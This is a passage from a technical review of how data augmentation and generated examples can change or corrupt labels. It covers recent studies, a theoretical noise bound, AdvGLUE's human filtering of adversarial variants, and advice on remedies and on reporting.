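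Their direct evidence for this is thin. They mapped the areas that influenced the network's answers, using three photographs from which they had cropped only the background. The network trained with RICAP responded mainly to these background pieces, while the one trained without it responded to many scattered areas. The maps show that the RICAP network learned to use backgrounds, but not that doing so made it more accurate. A network that relies on sky to recognise aeroplanes may do worse on one in a hangar, and a test set with the same typical backgrounds as the training photographs won't reveal the problem.

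In another test, they left the photographs whole and mixed only the labels, and the error rate rose to between 63% and 69%. They blame excessively soft labels. But at the mildest setting, most labels gave the correct class over 80% of the weight, so the network should have learned to choose it. Such a high error rate suggests that something else may have gone wrong in training.

### Whether checking labels improves training

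In *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents*, Monfared, Flek and Karimi (2026) compared reviews generated with and without label checks. Aspect-based sentiment analysis means finding what a review comments on and whether each comment is positive, negative or neutral. In "The food was great but the service was slow", "food" is positive and "service" is negative.

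A program chose terms and sentiments from real reviews and had the language model Qwen2.5 write a sentence to match. The unchecked version kept every sentence. The checked version confirmed that every term appeared exactly as specified, then asked Qwen2.5 whether the sentiments were right. If a sentence failed either check, the program discarded it and requested another. One rejected sentence called a balcony cramped but praised the view, when the label for "balcony" was supposed to be negative.

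The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two models trained on real reviews plus an equal number of generated ones. Each score is an average over four datasets and three runs.

| Model and task | Real reviews only | With unchecked reviews | With checked reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, finding the terms | 88.2 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| T5-Base, judging the sentiment | 86.7 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
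| T5-Base, both | 78.8 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| Tk-Instruct, finding the terms | 89.5 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Tk-Instruct, judging the sentiment | 88.3 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Tk-Instruct, both | 80.8 | 78.4 | 80.3 |

Training with checked reviews gave higher scores than training with unchecked ones in all six comparisons, but higher scores than training with real reviews alone in only four. The gap between checked and unchecked reviews was much wider when there were no real reviews to dilute the errors. T5-Base, trained only on generated reviews to do both tasks, scored 39.2 with checks and 31.3 without.

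Monfared and colleagues estimated label quality with a separately trained copy of Tk-Instruct. Across both tasks, its predictions matched the labels of 34% of checked reviews and 18% of unchecked ones. These figures include the model's mistakes, so the true rates are probably higher. The version with checks also copied the style and length of real reviews in a separate step, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

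A larger comparison was less favourable to generated text. In *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, Inoshita (2026) tested 11 methods on seven datasets, using 5,000 real examples from each, and added about one example for each real one. The reference method, EmbSMOTE, blends the embeddings of two texts from the same class, then adds a copy of the real text in that class whose embedding is closest to the blend. Because it only copies real texts, its labels are as accurate as the originals.

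Most methods scored about the same when the classes were of similar size. In GoEmotions-28, a set of comments labelled with 28 emotions, the largest class was over 500 times the size of the smallest. Macro F1 on this set was 0.182 without augmentation and 0.292 with EmbSMOTE. The best of the established language-model methods scored 0.257, and CIEGAD, which uses a language-model judge to discard poor examples, scored 0.229. Language-model methods beat EmbSMOTE significantly in only two comparisons, both on nearly balanced data and by less than 0.01.

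Inoshita concludes that preserving the structure of each class matters more than producing diverse text. Only about 60% of EmbSMOTE's texts were unique, and across methods the share of unique texts was almost unrelated to the score. A wider vocabulary was associated with better scores, though, so some kinds of diversity may help.

The proposed explanation for the weaker results is that language models wrote texts that didn't belong to their assigned class. This is plausible, but nobody relabelled the texts to check. Many texts also differed in length from real comments, which could have harmed training even if every label was correct.

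A method that only inserts random punctuation scored 0.284 on GoEmotions-28, up from 0.182. Punctuation adds almost no information about emotions, so most of the improvement must have another cause. The classifier went through its training data three times in every case, so doubling the data also doubled the number of training steps. Longer training could explain much of the gain here, and perhaps some of the gain in the study of children's answers.

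The two 2026 studies made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Monfared and colleagues found that label checks helped when they compared checked text with unchecked text. Inoshita found that a method with a judge did badly compared with copies of real text. Checking may improve generated examples without making them better than the originals.

The amount of real data matters too. The table shows macro F1 on a version of the same comments with 13 emotions.

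| Real training examples | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSMOTE | 0.074 | 0.184 | 0.394 | 0.597 |
| CIEGAD | 0.079 | 0.200 | 0.380 | 0.521 |

CIEGAD was slightly ahead with 1,000 examples or fewer, but by less than the typical variation between runs. With 5,000 it was clearly behind. This fits the theoretical result for blended examples described earlier, that errors in the new labels matter more as the original data grows.

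CIEGAD's score also depended on its language model. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with the newer Qwen3-8B raised the score on GoEmotions-28 from 0.229 to 0.281, which isn't significantly different from EmbSMOTE's. Both language models are small, so the best current ones may do better.

A fairer experiment would train the same model for the same number of steps on three datasets of equal size. The first would contain repeated copies of the original examples, the second the originals plus variants with inherited labels, and the third the originals plus the same variants with fresh human labels. Any difference in test scores between training on the second and third datasets would show how much the false labels hurt performance.

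### Theoretical limits on noisy training

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, analyse data in which a share η of the labels is already wrong before augmentation. They prove that after K training steps, the model's error exceeds the best possible error on clean data by at most an amount of the order of

1/√K + σΔₓ + ησΔᵧ

Here σ limits how quickly the error can change, Δₓ is the average distance that augmentation moves an example, and Δᵧ is the average size of a label error. If the largest acceptable excess error is ε, then after long training the limit guarantees success only when

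η < (ε − σΔₓ) / (σΔᵧ)

Suppose σ and Δᵧ are both 1 and ε is 0.3. Without augmentation, the guarantee covers data with up to 30% wrong labels. If augmentation moves examples by an average of 0.1, the limit falls to 20%, and at an average of 0.3 it falls to zero.

Zheng and Teng conclude that the risks of augmenting noisy data may outweigh the benefits. But their formula gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be far lower. The formula also measures how far an example moves, which is a poor guide to whether its label is still true, as the altered handwritten digits showed.

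Zheng and Teng also give conditions for deciding whether augmentation increases or reduces the effect of wrong labels. Under one, the effect increases if augmentation moves examples far enough compared with the distance at which the model's prediction changes. Another is meant to identify both helpful and harmful cases, but it requires two distances to differ by at least 2. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, both distances are also between 0 and 1, so the condition can never be met. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that this condition is loose, and they ran no experiments.

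Zheng and Teng started from experiments that Pereira and colleagues published in 2022. According to Zheng and Teng, augmentation could help substantially with 80% of labels wrong if the errors didn't depend on the content of individual examples. When the errors did depend on content, augmentation helped little and sometimes did harm. This supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. Label flips caused by augmentation usually depend on content, which makes them systematic.

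### False labels in a test set

Suppose a two-class model is 95% accurate, both on original examples and on their variants. Augmentation has flipped the correct label of 200 out of 1,000 variants, but the test still uses the inherited labels. The model gets 760 of the 800 unflipped variants right. It also classifies 190 of the 200 flipped variants correctly, but the test marks those answers wrong. Its 10 mistakes on flipped variants happen to match the old labels and count as correct. The score is therefore

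(760 + 10) / 1,000 = 77%

This looks like an 18-point loss of accuracy, although the model handled the variants as well as the originals.

The same test can make a worse model look better, such as one that is 95% accurate on the originals but always gives a variant the same answer as its source, even if someone has deleted a "not".

| Model | Score with inherited labels | Score with correct labels |
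|---|---|---|
| Classifies each variant correctly 95% of the time | 77% | 95% |
| Repeats its answer to the source | 95% | 77% |

Someone choosing the more robust model by its score would pick the wrong one. Knowing the flip rate f isn't enough to correct the scores. If a model's mistakes are unrelated to the flips, its true accuracy is (score − f) / (1 − 2f), which gives the correct 95% for the first model. For the second it gives an impossible 125%, because that model makes most of its mistakes on the flipped variants. Correcting both scores requires relabeling the individual variants.

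### How many attacks survived a human check

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, measured how much a human check can change such results. They applied published attacks to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and used the results to build a benchmark called AdvGLUE. A variant had to pass several filters:

1. It had to fool two other models as well as the one it was designed to fool.
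2. If the attack replaced words, it could change no more than 15% of them. For attacks that rewrote whole sentences, the researchers kept the variants most similar to their sources.
3. At least four of five trained crowd workers had to agree on its label.
4. That label had to match the original.

For most attacks, these filters together removed more than 85% of the variants. The automatic filters removed about 60% to 80%. Of the variants that reached people, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed, and 20% to 30% failed because the workers agreed on a different label. With figures near the middle of these ranges, 1,000 successful variants would shrink to 300 after the automatic filters and to about 120 after the human check.

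The paper's summary says that around 90% of the variants changed the meaning or misled people, but this claim is too strong. Most failed an automatic filter, often because they didn't fool the other models, and nobody checked their labels. Variants that fool a classifier are more likely to be ones whose correct label has flipped, so requiring them to fool three models may also have raised the human rejection rate.

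Many attacks succeeded on well over half of the examples before filtering, but afterward every attack's success rate was below 11% on every task. Filtering also changed the ranking of attacks, as the table shows for a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Attack | Success rate before filtering | Success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| T3, which rewrites sentences | 91.2% | 3.4% |
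| TextBugger, which adds typos | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| TextFooler, which replaces words | 61.5% | 1.6% |

T3 seemed the strongest attack until the researchers removed its doubtful variants. TextBugger did best after filtering, probably because people can usually understand a word despite a typo.

The final benchmark was still difficult for the models of the time. ELECTRA, for example, averaged 93.2 on GLUE but 41.7 on AdvGLUE. Since the researchers kept only attacks that had fooled several models, the drop doesn't show how often ordinary changes cause mistakes. About a third of the examples did not go through the new human check. Some of these had meaningless additions such as "and true is true", which the researchers considered safe by definition, and others came from datasets written by people.

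### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on whether the variants are for training or testing, and on how their labels failed.

| Remedy | Best suited to | Main cost | Avoid it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the variant | Invalid variants | Less data, and possibly less balanced classes | A validator rejects many difficult but correct variants |
| Relabel it | Clear flips | Human time for every variant | People can't agree on a label |
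| Soften its label | Ambiguous training variants | Several answers per variant, or a tested recognition curve | The correct label has clearly changed |
| Down-weight it | Large training sets with an imperfect validator | Less influence for good variants too | The data is for testing |
| Weaken the change | Failures linked to one change, strength or class | Less variety | Failures are spread evenly |

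Researchers should check every variant in a test set if possible. They can drop invalid variants, relabel those whose correct label has clearly changed, and report ambiguous ones separately. They should make these decisions before seeing any model's answers, since otherwise they may remove the variants on which a favoured model did badly. If they can't check everything, a smaller test set with reliable labels is usually better than a large one with an unknown share of wrong labels.

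Relabelling keeps the most data for training. Out of 1,000 GloVe variants in the study of children's answers, about 680 would keep their label, 150 would need a different one and 170 would be incoherent. Dropping the last two groups leaves 680 examples, while relabelling the 150 leaves 830. Those 150 may also be especially useful, because the model can learn from them which small edits change the answer. But people would have to read all 1,000 variants whether they drop or relabel them.

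Dropping variants can unbalance the classes. If two classes have 1,000 variants each and a filter removes 40% of one and 5% of the other, 600 and 950 remain. Researchers can generate more variants for the smaller class, as long as they check the new ones too.

Softening works best when individual people are unsure or disagree, as with a badly blurred photograph. ReLabel and the strength-based curves described earlier soften labels for image changes, and Collins and colleagues got their best result with blended images by using people's reported uncertainty. Softening doesn't suit a mixture of clear cases. If rotation turns 20% of 6s into 9s, labelling every rotated 6 "0.8 six, 0.2 nine" makes the label inaccurate for all of them.

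Down-weighting multiplies each variant's contribution to the training error by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a training set has 1,000 correctly labelled originals and 1,000 variants, 300 of which have false labels. At full weight, the falsely labelled variants carry 15% of the total weight. With a weight of 0.5 they carry 10%, and with a weight of 0.1 about 3%, but then the correctly labelled variants have little influence too. A more efficient method is to give each variant its own weight, based on a validator that researchers have tested against human judgments.

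Weakening or redesigning a change is often the remedy that takes the least work, because one correction fixes every future variant. Kovatchev and colleagues had experts list synonyms that fit each question. For example, "men" could become "burglars" in answers about one film, although the words mean different things elsewhere. The experts produced 626 synonyms for 148 words, and these preserved more labels than any of the automatic word replacements. The researchers also limited swaps to neighbouring words rather than any two words. A redesigned change needs a new test because it may fail in new ways.

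### What to report

A percentage of preserved labels means little without details of how the researchers obtained it. A useful report includes:

- the original labelling question, the changes and their strengths
- how the researchers chose the variants, and whether they did so before or after filtering
- who relabelled them, how many people saw each one, and whether they could see the inherited label
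- the numbers of preserved, flipped, invalid and ambiguous variants, for each class and change where possible
- the same people's answers on unaltered examples
- what happened to the failures, including how many variants each filter removed
- model scores with and without the doubtful variants

If privacy and copyright allow, researchers should also publish the variants and each person's answers, so that others can apply a different rule for agreement. A short report, with invented numbers, might read:

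We back-translated 5,000 film reviews and, before any filtering, relabelled 400 variants, each from a different review. Five people who could not see the inherited label answered "positive", "negative", "none of these" or "cannot tell", and we required four to agree. Of the variants, 352 kept their label, 20 flipped, 12 were invalid and 16 were ambiguous. Of 400 unaltered reviews, 384 kept their label, 6 flipped, 2 were invalid and 8 were ambiguous. Measured against all the recorded labels, the model's accuracy was 91% on the originals and 84% on the variants. When we counted only items whose label people had confirmed, it was 93% on the originals and 88% on the variants.

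Accuracy fell by seven points with the inherited labels but by five with labels that people had confirmed. Even the unaltered reviews had a few doubtful labels.
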